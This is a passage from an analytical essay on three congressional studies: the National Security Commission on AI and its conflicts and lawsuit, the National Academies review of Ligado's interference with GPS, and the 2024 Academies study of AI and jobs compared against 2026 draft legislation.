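In Section 247 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2022, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to tell the defense committees whether the department intended to implement each of the final report's recommendations that concerned it, according to Stanford HAI, a university AI institute. The department also had to report what it was doing about them and how much it was spending on each activity (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*). Section 1051 had contained no such requirement, and Congress never added one for the RAND study.

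The same act created a commission on biotechnology with similar duties. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, called the AI commission "successful" when it welcomed the new one. Work was a senior fellow at CNAS, so its praise may not be impartial, but Congress's decision to reuse the format is a reasonable sign that legislators were satisfied with it.

Congress had reasons apart from the commission to pass AI legislation in 2020. Members of both parties were worried about China, and RAND had just told the defense committees that the Pentagon was badly prepared. Some AI provisions would have passed without the commission, but details such as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's direct line to the deputy secretary of defense are harder to explain without it.

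### Three proposals in 2026

Congress enacted the chip tax credit at 25 percent in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and raised it to 35 percent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. The commission can claim only a little responsibility for this, because the world was short of chips when it reported, and President Biden had already promised the industry billions of dollars and ordered a review of supply chains.

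Congress adopted the National AI Research Resource in a reduced form. The resource was meant to give academic researchers and students the data and computing power that only large companies can afford. The commission's advice led Congress to order a task force, in the 2021 defense law, to plan the resource. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024, partly with computing that technology companies contributed, and in 2025 began looking for an organization to run a permanent center. Other groups, including Stanford's AI institute, had also campaigned for the resource.

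The Technology Competitiveness Council seems never to have been created. The commission suggested a similar body in its October 2020 report, while Trump was president, and in 2021 it gave Biden a draft executive order to establish the council, which he did not sign (NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021)). In June 2022 two Republicans and two Democrats in the House introduced a bill to create it. C4ISRNET (2022) linked the bill to the commission's findings, but the bill expired at the end of that Congress. The commission's former executive director was still asking for the council in 2023. A plausible reason for the failure is that the White House already had a National Security Council, an economic council and a science office, each of which would have lost some authority to a new body under the vice president.

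Congress was willing to fund factories in members' states and to order plans, but changing who has power inside the White House required a president who wanted the change. The JAIC's reporting line also changed who had power, and it did not last.

### Commissioners with something to sell

Four commissioners worked for companies that sell cloud computing and AI to the government. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy was chief executive of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz ran Microsoft's research labs, and Andrew Moore was head of AI at Google Cloud. Schmidt had left Google's management but advised its parent company, Alphabet, until 2020. He also headed the list of investors in Rebellion Defense, an AI company founded in 2019, and chaired the Defense Innovation Board for part of the commission's term (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think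 Tank Emerges*).

In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion among those four companies. The commission did not award the contract, but the companies were likely to benefit if the government followed advice to adopt AI faster and spend far more on it.

When a reporter asked about bias, Horvitz replied that the commission had consulted civil society groups and academics. He also said he had abstained from work on recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector. He and Moore abstained on two of the report's 16 chapters, and VentureBeat reported no abstentions by Catz or Jassy. Another commissioner, Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argued that academia, large technology companies, traditional defense contractors and small businesses all needed to play a part.

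In 2019 a handful of companies held much of the practical knowledge of building large AI systems, and a commission without their people would have known less. The report also included points the companies had little reason to like, such as a warning that concentration in the AI industry was stifling competition. The research resource was meant to reduce that concentration, though it would have to buy computing power, possibly from the same companies.

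Abstaining helps when a recommendation favors one company or one kind of contract. It does little when members have an interest in the report's overall argument that the government should buy a lot of AI soon. The Academies' conflict rules did not apply to the commission, and the legislators who appointed the executives knew who employed them.

### The lawsuit over closed meetings

In its first year the full commission met five times, always in private and without public notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, asked for the commission's records and access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019 when it got neither (EPIC).

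The government first argued that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply because the commission was not an agency. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this in December. The government then argued that, as an agency, the commission could not also be an advisory committee, which a separate law requires to open its meetings.

In June 2020, McFadden also rejected the argument that the commission could not be an advisory committee because it was an agency. He was ruling in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Federal law has two definitions of an agency. The broad one, used for records requests, covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had made the commission one. The narrow one covers only bodies with real authority of their own. The commission could not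 issue subpoenas or make binding decisions, so it did not meet the narrow definition and could be an advisory committee too. McFadden also pointed out that Congress had exempted the Solarium commission from both openness laws in the same act, and so could have exempted the AI commission if it had wanted to.

The commission then held public meetings, and the two sides settled in July 2021 (Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021)). In the preface to the final report, the commissioners presented transparency as one of their two guiding principles. They cited five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages released and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment, but did not mention there that a judge had ordered much of this.

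The ruling came rather late to affect the advice Congress adopted. The March 2020 proposals had gone to Congress three months earlier, and the House was already drafting its bill. The public could watch the commissioners debate the final report, but that report had less effect on legislation.

Schmidt's commission did reach consensus under the open-meetings law, which Dam had thought impossible for his encryption committee. But there were two abstentions, and the commission had first worked out many of its positions in private.

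EPIC obtained emails to or from Catz, Horvitz, Jassy, Moore and Schmidt. Its published summary identifies no email showing a company dictating a recommendation. The summary quotes an internal report on China that called mass surveillance a "killer application" for AI but also described the consequences of China's use of AI as "draconian".

### A mandate to "advance" AI

Inside Defense noted that the commission had approached most of its findings "through the lens of competition with China." This was close to what Congress had asked for. The commission's mandate was to advance AI for national security, so it could recommend ways to do that but had little room to recommend that the government hold back.

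The commissioners thought the danger was urgent. They wrote that China could overtake the United States as the leading center of AI innovation within a decade, and that Chinese progress worried them only because a "single-party authoritarian regime" ruled the country (NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*). Schmidt said that "we are ahead but that they are catching up".

The commission opposed a global ban on AI weapons because it believed that a ban was not in America's interest and that China and Russia would ignore any promise to comply. It preferred technical standards for such weapons and a security dialogue with China that would cover testing and military doctrine. The Times Free Press noted that Google itself had avoided AI weapons on ethical grounds.

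The argument about cheating is serious, because inspectors can't easily tell from outside whether a drone picks its own targets. But the commission also wanted the United States to promise never to let machines decide to use nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. That promise would be just as hard to verify. The two positions are compatible only if Russia and China have their own reasons to keep the nuclear promise, which is plausible, since no government wants a software error to start a nuclear war. A country would, however, gain an advantage by cheating with autonomous drones. The commission's case therefore depends more on rivals' incentives than on verification.

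Privacy and civil liberties groups objected mainly to the lack of firm rules. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) acknowledged that the commission had proposed mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems, a stronger role for the government's privacy oversight board and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. The commission had not asked Congress to forbid any use of AI. EPIC had told the commission that it could not "simply kick the can down the road". Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said the government needed civil rights protections before intelligence agencies and the military deployed AI systems widely.

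The commissioners answered that they had discussed the hard questions in public, had consulted ethicists as well as strategists, and wanted AI to reflect American values. Moore said the country had to develop technology that preserved those values while preparing for a world where "not everyone is doing that".

Congress listed ethics in the commission's mandate, and the commission devoted a chapter to democratic values. But Congress had also told it to advance AI. The commission could recommend safeguards that make people trust the technology, and it did, but it would have had to stretch its instructions a long way to recommend that the military or the police not use AI.

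### The private successor

The commission closed on October 1, 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which would make recommendations on AI and other emerging technologies (SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021)). His family's nonprofit funded it. Work and Mac Thornberry joined him. Thornberry was a former chair of the House Armed Services Committee, and Congress had named the 2021 defense law for him. The commission's executive director, Yll Bajraktari, became SCSP's chief executive, and many of the commission's staff moved with him.

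The new body promoted the commission's proposals. In 2023 Bajraktari told a Senate forum on AI that Congress should provide the $32 billion for research, fund the research resource and create the Technology Competitiveness Council (Bajraktari, in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*). He also asked for measures the commission's critics had wanted sooner, such as regulators who would focus on the uses of AI with the biggest consequences for society.

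Study committees usually dissolve when they report, leaving nobody paid to pursue their recommendations. Schmidt used his own money to fund a private organization to pursue the commission's. A spokesperson said that lawyers would closely monitor potential conflicts of interest, but the open-records and open-meetings laws that EPIC had used against the commission do not apply to private organizations.

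## The 2022 study of interference with GPS

In April 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses private use of radio frequencies, allowed a company called Ligado to run a ground-based wireless network on frequencies close to those of GPS. The Defense Department objected, and in the defense law of January 2021, which also contained many of the AI commission's proposals, Congress ordered the National Academies to review the engineering behind the decision. When the Academies' committee reported in September 2022, Ligado and the department each announced that the findings supported its own position. By August 2026 Ligado still had not built the network.

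### A strong signal next to a weak one

GPS satellites send their main civilian signal at 1575.42 MHz, in a band that runs from 1559 to 1610 MHz. The FCC let Ligado's towers transmit at 1526–1536 MHz and its customers' devices at 1627.5–1637.5 and 1646.5–1656.5 MHz, so the network would stay outside the GPS band. But GPS signals are very faint when they reach the ground. By the figures in the National Academies' *Analysis of Potential Interference Issues Related to FCC Order 20-48* (2023), a Ligado tower's signal ten meters from the tower would be more than 100 billion times as strong as the GPS signal. A receiver that doesn't filter out the neighboring frequencies well enough will have trouble picking up GPS.

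It is hard to say who is at fault for the interference, because Ligado would be transmitting only where the FCC allowed it to, while many GPS receivers date from a time when that part of the spectrum was quiet.

The dispute was already about 15 years old. The FCC first let Ligado's predecessor add ground transmitters to its satellite service in 2004, and tightened the conditions a year later because of worries about interference with GPS. The company offered no commercial ground service before 2020, according to the Federal Circuit's ruling in a later lawsuit, *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (2026). Ligado applied again in late 2015, after reaching agreements with makers of GPS devices. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that represents other federal users of the spectrum, told the FCC in 2019 and 2020 that the interference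 problem remained. The FCC approved the network anyway, though two of the commissioners who voted for it called the decision extremely close. Among other conditions, the FCC required Ligado to work directly with any federal agency that expected the network to affect its GPS devices.

### What Congress asked

Section 1663 of the act required the Secretary of Defense to seek an independent technical review of the FCC's order from the National Academies. The Defense Department therefore held the contract, even though it was a party to the dispute. The agency that holds the contract for an Academies study normally pays for it.

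Congress had already favored the department in neighboring sections of the law. Section 1661 barred the department from spending money to refit its GPS devices against interference from Ligado's frequencies. Section 1662 barred it from contracting with companies that used those frequencies on the ground, unless the Secretary certified that this use did not harm its GPS devices.

The statement of task contained three questions:

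1. Which of two ways of measuring interference better protects GPS and military operations?
2. How much potential did Ligado's network have to harm GPS, other satellite services and military operations?
3. Were the FCC's remedies feasible, practical and effective for the Defense Department?

The committee stressed that its task did not include judging whether the FCC had made the right decision. The FCC had to weigh harm to existing users against the value of a new network, and the committee was not asked to assess that value.

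Michael McQuade of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the 11-member committee, whose members came mostly from universities, technology companies and research laboratories. They heard from Ligado, the Defense Department, the FCC's engineers, GPS manufacturers, Iridium (a satellite communications company), pilots and surveyors.

### Background noise or wrong position

The GPS industry wanted to measure noise, and considered interference excessive if it cut the ratio of signal to noise by 1 decibel (dB) or more. A GPS receiver continually estimates this ratio, which measures how far the satellite signal stands out from the background. A 1 dB loss means that the noise has risen by about 26 percent.

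Ligado wanted to judge interference by its effect on position accuracy. In this method, testers put a receiver at a known location, record its position errors with and without Ligado's signal, and call the interference harmful only if the errors grow.

The two measures give different results because most receivers have more signal than they need. According to the National Academies' 2022 briefing slides, receivers can often tolerate 6 to 15 times the interfering power that causes a 1 dB loss before they perform worse. If the interference simply adds to the background noise, that corresponds to a loss of roughly 4 to 7 dB. A driver following directions would not notice a 1 dB loss, although it would already count as a violation under the noise measure.

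Measuring position can miss harm from interference, especially when testers average the errors. In one test of a high-precision receiver, the average error stayed about the same as the interference grew, but the spread of the errors, which would matter to a surveyor, increased more than fourfold at a power level that the receiver would meet more than 100 meters from a tower. A receiver that loses a few satellites near the horizon may still report the right position, but it becomes easier to deceive with fake signals. Some users, such as telephone networks, use GPS for the time rather than for position.

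The tests each side relied on followed the same division. The Department of Transportation tested 80 receivers to find the power at which each lost 1 dB of signal quality. Roberson and Associates, a consulting firm sponsored by Ligado, tested 27 and found no correlation between a 1 dB loss and position errors. A federal testing network, also working for Ligado, tested only 14 devices but recorded several kinds of performance, and was the only one to release all its raw data. It also saw signal quality drift by 2 to 3 dB with no Ligado signal present, which makes a 1 dB limit awkward to apply.

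The committee concluded that neither approach, as its supporters had proposed it, dealt effectively with the risk. It thought the noise measure was more informative, because the ratio of signal to noise predicts whether a receiver can find satellites, track them and measure precisely. But it objected to setting a single limit for every use. The committee wrote that it "likely would have chosen" the noise measure as the clear favorite if the question had allowed it to distinguish between uses.

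Choosing a measure would not have settled the question, because someone must also decide how close to a tower a receiver should work, how much buildings weaken the signal, and which receivers deserve protection. Nobody had told the committee whether to protect every receiver, only the common ones, or only the most important ones. A limit that protected every receiver would reward manufacturers for poor filters, since the worst designs would determine what users of neighboring frequencies could transmit.

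### Who would be harmed

The tests used different methods, but they all showed that most receivers would be fine. The committee concluded that most commercial receivers for general navigation, timing, cell phones and certified aviation would not suffer significant harm. Helicopters and drones were a partial exception. The FCC had kept towers away from the airspace that airplanes use under standard flight rules, but a rescue helicopter might have to fly closer to a tower.

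High-precision receivers, which surveyors and farmers use to measure to the centimeter, were the most vulnerable. Many older ones were designed to receive a wide range of frequencies because satellite companies used to broadcast corrections to the GPS signal in the band that Ligado's towers would use. The corrections did not move permanently to other frequencies until 2016. Of the 11 high-precision receivers in Roberson's tests, four showed no effect from the towers' signal, three recovered with a better antenna, and four were affected and had antennas that could not be changed. The committee thought Ligado's signals were unlikely to harm high-precision models sold after about 2012, and that manufacturers could build a receiver for any GPS use that would tolerate those signals.

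Iridium's terminals had a different problem, because their frequencies lie just below one of the bands that devices on Ligado's network would use. Near the top of Iridium's band, one such device could produce interference equal to a terminal's own background noise from 732 meters away with a clear line of sight, or from 51 meters away in a built-up area. At the bottom of the band, the distances fall to 40 and 16 meters. These figures come only from calculations, because the committee received no tests of Iridium equipment. The committee judged Iridium by a fixed noise threshold, which it had declined to do for GPS.

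The evidence on the military's own GPS receivers is harder to assess. The committee assumed that receivers certified for weapons could withstand jammers much stronger than Ligado's network, and thought interference with them very unlikely. In March 2022, however, the Defense Department told the committee that tests had shown harm to "critical national security mission capabilities". The department published no data. Members with clearances saw classified test results, and the committee discussed them in a classified annex. The encryption committee could tell the public that classified information did not affect its general argument, but readers of this report without a clearance can't tell whether the annex supports the department.

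### Remedies that needed cooperation

The FCC's order listed several remedies. Ligado could keep its transmitters away from certain places, turn them off on notice, or help agencies replace antennas and receivers. Ligado said it had committed to paying for such fixes.

The committee thought some ways of reducing interference would work well. At a fixed site such as a military base, keeping Ligado's transmitters 500 meters away from commercial receivers should be "highly effective and practical". Replacing an old commercial receiver would also work, though a high-precision one is expensive. Replacing parts of a weapon system would take too long, because the military must test and certify the system again. For Iridium, better filters or larger exclusion zones might help, but a zone around a base would not protect troops using Iridium terminals elsewhere after a hurricane.

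The committee concluded overall that the remedies might be effective but would often be impractical without the "extensive dialog" that the FCC had presumed. The department told the committee that, on NTIA's instructions, it had not engaged with Ligado since the order, while petitions against the order were pending. The government was therefore partly responsible for the impracticality, and Congress had added to it by forbidding the department to pay for refitting its devices.

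### One study, two press releases

The committee expected people to quote its report selectively and opened its briefing slides with a warning against doing so, but people still quoted it selectively in the statements that followed.

| Subject | The committee | Ligado | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPS receivers | Most will not suffer significant harm | The same | Not mentioned |
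| High-precision receivers | The most vulnerable class | A small share of "very old and poorly designed" devices may need upgrading | The network will interfere with them |
| Iridium terminals | Harm at up to 732 meters | Not mentioned | They will suffer harm |
| Noise measure | Better if done properly, but 1 dB is too strict | Not mentioned | Better if correctly applied |
| Remedies | May work, often impractical without talks | An upgrade program is ready | Impractical, too costly and possibly ineffective |

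Ligado Networks (2022) said the study confirmed that its network could "co-exist with GPS". The company's statement did not mention Iridium, and its description of some receivers as "poorly designed" is unfair, since they had worked well in the conditions their makers built them for. Ligado also said that no federal agency had come forward with outdated devices, but this proves little because NTIA had told the department not to engage with the company.

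The Department of Defense's *Press Release on the NASEM Section 1663 Report* left out the finding that most receivers would be fine. It correctly reported that the committee preferred the noise measure, but didn't mention that the committee had rejected the 1 dB limit as a general standard. It also stated that remedies were impractical, when the committee had concluded only that they might often be. NTIA took the department's side and said the study gave the FCC "an important opportunity to reconsider" the authorization.

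The committee used "harmful interference" in two senses, which made this easier. In the FCC's rules, the phrase means interference that endangers a navigation or safety service, or that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts another lawful service. The committee wrote it in capitals when it meant the FCC's term, and in lower case when it meant only that a receiver was working less well. The conclusions the department quoted, about high-precision receivers and Iridium, are in lower case, so they are not findings that the network failed the FCC's test. Two months later, the National Academies added notes to the slides to show which meaning applied.

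### A license that Ligado could not use

NTIA petitioned the FCC in May 2020 to suspend and reconsider its order. On January 19, 2021, the FCC declined to suspend it. Eight other parties had asked for reconsideration, and all of those petitions were still pending in September 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine Report on Ligado Networks*. In the case the Federal Circuit decided in March 2026, Ligado was still arguing that the FCC had made no relevant change to its authorization.

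The delay suited the network's opponents. Ligado's license required cooperation with the agencies, but the agencies would not deal with Ligado until the FCC ruled on the petitions, and the FCC did not rule. The FCC could have ended the deadlock by ruling either way, but section 1663 directed the Defense Department, not the FCC, to commission the review.

Ligado sued the government in October 2023, in a case it now values at $39 billion. It argued that the Defense Department had taken its property without compensation by using the spectrum and refusing to cooperate. In November 2024 the Court of Federal Claims let most of the case proceed. In March 2026 the Federal Circuit agreed that the lower court could hear the case, but sent back the main question of whether a radio license is property that the government must pay for. The judges noted that Ligado's right to operate depended on cooperation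 that the FCC's order did not seem to compel. Neither court had to decide whether the network would harm GPS.

Ligado filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2025. It has since proposed letting AST SpaceMobile use its frequencies to connect satellites directly to phones. Aviation groups and Iridium oppose this too. Neenan (2026) reports in *Aviation Groups, Iridium Still Don’t Like Ligado-AST Space Mobile Deal* that they argued the deal would make it effectively impossible for Ligado to build the ground network. In a letter that appears in RNT Foundation's *GPS Spectrum Wars* (2026), NTIA asked the FCC to seek comment on guidance for protecting GPS from satellite-to-phone devices that transmit between 1610 and 1660.5 MHz. That range includes both bands that the FCC gave to Ligado's devices in 2020.

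### Ignored, or asked the wrong question?

Officials and Ligado quoted the study within days, but there is no sign that it changed anyone's position. The committee also wanted the FCC and NTIA to test proposed uses together, with criteria agreed in advance. The two agencies' new agreement to coordinate is not evidence of the study's influence, because they signed it on August 1, 2022, five weeks before the committee's findings came out.

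Congress asked the committee to choose between two methods that the parties had already argued over for years, and the committee declined to choose. A mandate to work out a limit on interference would have been more useful, because it would have given the FCC something to adopt. The committee thought experts could develop a sensible limit for reasonably well-designed receivers, and that the FCC could then promise manufacturers to keep neighboring signals below a stated level for a fixed number of years.

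Even a good limit would have left open the hardest decision, which was whether a new network was worth replacing some surveyors' equipment and restricting where people could rely on Iridium. Engineers can estimate those effects, but the FCC or Congress has to decide who should bear them. A better question would probably not have got the network built either. The agencies stopped dealing with Ligado in 2020, and Congress restricted the department's spending and contracts in the same law that ordered the study, so the obstacles were in place before the committee first met.

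## The 2024 study of artificial intelligence and jobs

The GPS committee studied a dispute that had hardly changed in years, while the committee on artificial intelligence and jobs studied a technology that was changing quickly. Congress ordered the study in January 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month before the report was due. The National Academies published the study in November 2024, nearly two years late. The committee mainly asked for faster and better data on how AI affects work. By 2026 members of both parties had written bills to collect such data, but there is little sign that they got the idea from the study.

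### The order and the committee

Section 5105 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 required the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, to contract with the Academies for a study of AI's effect on the workforce, according to *CIV*, an online summary of the section. A report with findings and recommendations was due to Congress within two years. NSF had much less at stake than the Defense Department did in the GPS study, although it funds the kind of research the committee ended up requesting.

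Under its statement of task, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) had to build on a 2017 Academies study, *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce*. The study committee's official name ended with the words "An Update". Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, led both studies.

The other eight members included the economists David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Laura Tyson. Three members worked for companies: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had also sat on Schmidt's AI commission; Nela Richardson of the payroll company ADP; and Manuela Veloso of the bank J.P. Morgan Chase. ADP has a huge set of salary records, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn, which has a huge set of résumés. The committee later named both data sets among those it wanted companies to share. It therefore had inside knowledge of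 the subject, but two members' employers had an interest in the terms of sharing.

### ChatGPT and the missed deadline

The National Academies committee missed its two-year deadline at the start of January 2023. The delay was lucky, because a report delivered on time would have been written before the public had heard of ChatGPT and would have been out of date within weeks. In the published version, the committee called the year after ChatGPT's launch a "major inflection point" and devoted much of its analysis to large language models, which could write computer programs, summarize documents and hold conversations in dozens of languages. Earlier office software had mostly taken over routine tasks that a programmer could spell out in advance. Language models could sometimes do work that needed flexibility and improvisation, so the workers most exposed in the near term were now people who worked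 with information. The committee's examples were paralegals, customer service agents, software developers, commercial writers, editors, translators and many managers.

Despite the extra time, the report was dated when it came out. In its conclusion, the committee described GPT-4 and Gemini as released "just over the past year", but GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, 20 months before the Academies released the study on November 21, 2024. The committee also found that language models could "fail to reason correctly" from given facts. Two months before the study's release, OpenAI had introduced o1, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the lag was unavoidable, because a consensus study has to go through outside review after the committee finishes writing.

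### Productivity, pay and expertise

The committee was fairly optimistic about productivity. It cited estimates that AI could raise annual productivity growth from about 1.4 percent to 3 percent or more over the coming decade. At 3 percent, productivity would rise about 34 percent in ten years, instead of 15 percent. (The summary gives the same estimate for GDP growth, which differs because it also depends on how many people work.) The committee expected gains to come faster than with earlier technologies because AI runs on computers that companies already own and people can instruct it in plain English. Studies had already found gains in customer service, software development and writing.

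But the committee found hardly any effect on the economy as a whole, possibly because few companies had adopted AI yet. The large gains also depended on displaced workers finding work at least as productive as their old jobs. If they didn't, or if they moved too slowly, AI could disrupt the labor market without making the country much richer. Even large gains might not reach workers, because real wages had grown more slowly than productivity for 20 to 30 years.

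The committee declined to predict whether AI would reduce total employment. American unemployment was very low, and an aging population meant employers would have trouble finding workers for years. If AI did reduce the demand for labor, the committee thought pay was more likely to fall than employment, because most people need wages to live on and tend to keep working for less when their skills lose value. Earnings are therefore a better gauge of AI's effects than employment.

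Most of the analysis is about expertise, which the committee defined as the knowledge or competence needed for a particular task, such as baking bread, taking vital signs or coding an app. Technology can make expertise less valuable, as tax software did for tax preparers, or create demand for new kinds, as computers did for software engineers. More than 60 percent of the job specialties that Americans worked in by 2018 hadn't existed in 1940, but the new jobs often went to different people from those who had lost out. Since the 1980s, technology had displaced workers faster than it created openings.

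The committee described three possible futures:

- **Polarization.** AI automates more office and production work. Demand for elite experts rises, and people with middling skills lose ground.
- **General replacement.** AI outperforms people at nearly everything, so human labor loses most of its value and governments have to find other ways to distribute income.
- **Wider expertise.** AI guides people with less training through tasks that used to need an expert. A nurse practitioner, for example, could diagnose and treat more conditions with less supervision from a doctor.

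The committee clearly hoped for expertise to become more widespread, though it called that scenario "more speculative". It thought general replacement of workers unlikely in the near future because of AI's limitations, a coming shortage of workers and the likelihood that new kinds of work would appear. It insisted that none of these outcomes was inevitable, since companies and governments decide whether to use AI to assist workers or replace them. This is true, but companies decide based on their costs, and replacing people is often cheaper. The committee partly conceded this when it wrote that it did not presume market outcomes would be socially desirable without good institutions. Its remedies were mild by comparison, including research on AI that complements workers and official checks on such products before publicly funded schools and hospitals adopt them.

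### "Opportunities" instead of recommendations

In Section 5105, Congress asked for recommendations, but the study offered "opportunities" instead. The encryption committee had made recommendations even though Congress had not asked for any. The 2024 study's summary lists 28 things that government or others could do. Fifteen of them begin with a call to support research, on subjects from product liability to retraining. A legislator could hardly object to any of the 28, but could not easily turn them into a bill.

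The committee left some of its stronger views out of the summary's list of opportunities. *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers*, an article in the job-training publication Work Shift, noted that the committee had compared American spending on unemployment insurance and job training, 0.3 percent of GDP, with Denmark's 3 percent. The committee also concluded that retraining would need "substantial public investments". The list gives no amount for this spending and mostly proposes studying which training works. The article criticized a "measured, often passive tone" and said the committee could have taken a more active position.

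The committee's caution was partly justified, because nobody in 2024 could know how capable AI would become. The committee sharply criticized consulting firms that published precise forecasts of job losses, and it wanted policies that would work under many possible futures. But it could still have said how much training money displaced workers would need in each of its scenarios, and who should pay.

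### Asking for better data again

The committee was more definite about data. *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (Blatt, 2024), the Academies' own announcement, quotes Brynjolfsson as saying that society needed "major improvements" in its capacity to sense, analyze and respond to AI developments. The committee compared this to a fighter pilot's need to observe, decide and act quickly. Official statistics show how many people have jobs, but they show much less about which companies are using AI, for what tasks, and how pay is changing for people with a given skill.

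The 2017 study had also called for combining government statistics with data from private companies. Seven years later, the government statistics had improved. The Census Bureau had a new Annual Business Survey that asked companies whether they used AI, and had linked the answers to its records on workers. It had also linked patent data to its records on employers and employees. This does not prove that the 2017 study had an effect, since the Census Bureau had its own reasons to modernize.

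Private companies had made much less progress. LinkedIn, ADP, the job site Indeed and the software company Workday had larger and more current data than the government could easily collect. Some companies published summaries but were reluctant to share the details because of privacy and competition. The National Academies committee proposed partnerships in which companies would share data on skills, wages and training, and workers would see up-to-date summaries. It also suggested exploring an independent nonprofit, chartered by the government, to run the sharing. Agencies could record data in common formats and use techniques that let several organizations calculate a joint result without sharing their records. Congress might need to change the law so that statistical agencies could share business data more widely.

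These proposals are the best place to look for the study's influence because they are specific enough to recognize if they appear in legislation.

### The 2026 draft, item by item

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026; Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). They published the 269-page draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. Most of the attention went to its rules for companies that build the most powerful AI models, but Title II is about the workforce.

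| The committee's proposal in 2024 | The June 2026 draft | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI use more often through government surveys | New or better questions on AI in five federal surveys within a year, without extra money | Close |
| Get companies to share data on skills, wages and training | Companies may volunteer data on how they use AI; the Labor Department publishes statistics at least every six months | Similar method, different data |
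| Explore a chartered nonprofit to run data sharing | A research hub inside the Labor Department, closing after four years | Not adopted |
| Common data formats across agencies | Federal standards for data on AI and work | Close |
| Let statistical agencies share business data more widely | A report on ways to give researchers secure access to individual records | Weaker |
| Identify which tasks AI affects | Prizes for tests that measure how well AI can automate or assist with tasks | Same aim |
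| Plan for a range of scenarios, including extreme ones | The hub must plan for a range of AI impacts | Close |
| Explore policies for radically more capable AI | A report on policy options, and a study of aid for workers who lose jobs to AI | Partial |
| A "career roadmap" for workers | States must consider the new forecasts when they list in-demand occupations | Loose |

The close matches are on ideas that almost anyone studying AI and jobs would suggest, so the score is less impressive than it looks. The draft omits the committee's most distinctive proposal, the chartered nonprofit. It also omits the plan to show workers current data on wages and skills, although it does let the Census Bureau seek payroll data from private companies for a pilot project on how workers move between occupations.

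The draft also departs from the committee's advice in places. The committee warned against trying to predict any specific future, but the draft would authorize $18 million over five years to forecast employment in at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead. That is more than it would authorize for any of its data-gathering provisions. The forecasters would give a range for each occupation, normally from the 20th to the 80th percentile, and the Labor Department would later publish a score of their accuracy. The ranges fit the committee's call for "wide error bands", but putting the most money into forecasts does not fit its preference for watching and reacting.

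The draft would also require employers who announce a mass layoff to state whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate what share of the job losses it caused. The committee didn't propose this. If the committee was right that AI was more likely to lower pay than to cut jobs, most of the effect would not appear in layoff notices.

### Where the text came from

The documented source of the labor data provisions is a Senate bill, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), which Jim Banks, Maggie Hassan and two other senators introduced in December 2025. Four of its sections reappear almost word for word as sections 241 to 244 of the House draft. The House draft also kept the Senate bill's cross-references in several places, where it refers officials to the comments they will collect "under section 101". Section 101 asks the public for comments in the Senate bill, but contains only definitions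 in the House draft.

Both bills also appear to include a $7 million prize fund for tests of what AI can automate, based on the description of the Senate bill in Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025).

It is unclear whether the Senate bill came from the Academies' study. The bill's findings state that policymakers, educators and workers need better data and forecasts, which is close to what the committee said, but they cite no study. The House draft's labor data provisions don't cite one either. The research hub has another likely source, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had already called for a hub with the same name to do recurring analyses and plan for a range of AI impacts.

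Later proposals in Congress resemble the study's recommendations, but any link between them is undocumented. The study may have helped by making it respectable for experts to ask for better data, though many people were asking for it by then. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2026), a policy brief from a research group on AI governance, counted six bills on AI and jobs in the year to mid-March 2026, with better data and training as their two main priorities. GovAI doubted that anyone could reliably attribute layoffs to AI. It also listed planning for drastic change among the things still to do, more than a year after the Academies' committee had asked for this.

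This activity had produced little by the summer. On July 23, a bipartisan group in the House introduced a stand-alone bill that drew on the June draft. The bill covered audits and transparency reports for the developers of the most powerful models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Six days later, Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported that two senators were still pushing for better data.

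### A commission for the same question

Some members of Congress wanted a new commission to study AI and jobs. On March 11, 2026, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* in the Senate. Obernolte and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the House version on April 21.

The leaders of both parties in Congress would choose the commission's ten voting members, four of them sitting members of Congress and six outside experts. Four deputy secretaries would join without votes. The commission would have to publish an interim report within seven months of the law's enactment and a final one within 13. The leaders would have 45 days to appoint members, and the first meeting could be as late as day 60, so the commissioners might have only five months to write the interim report.

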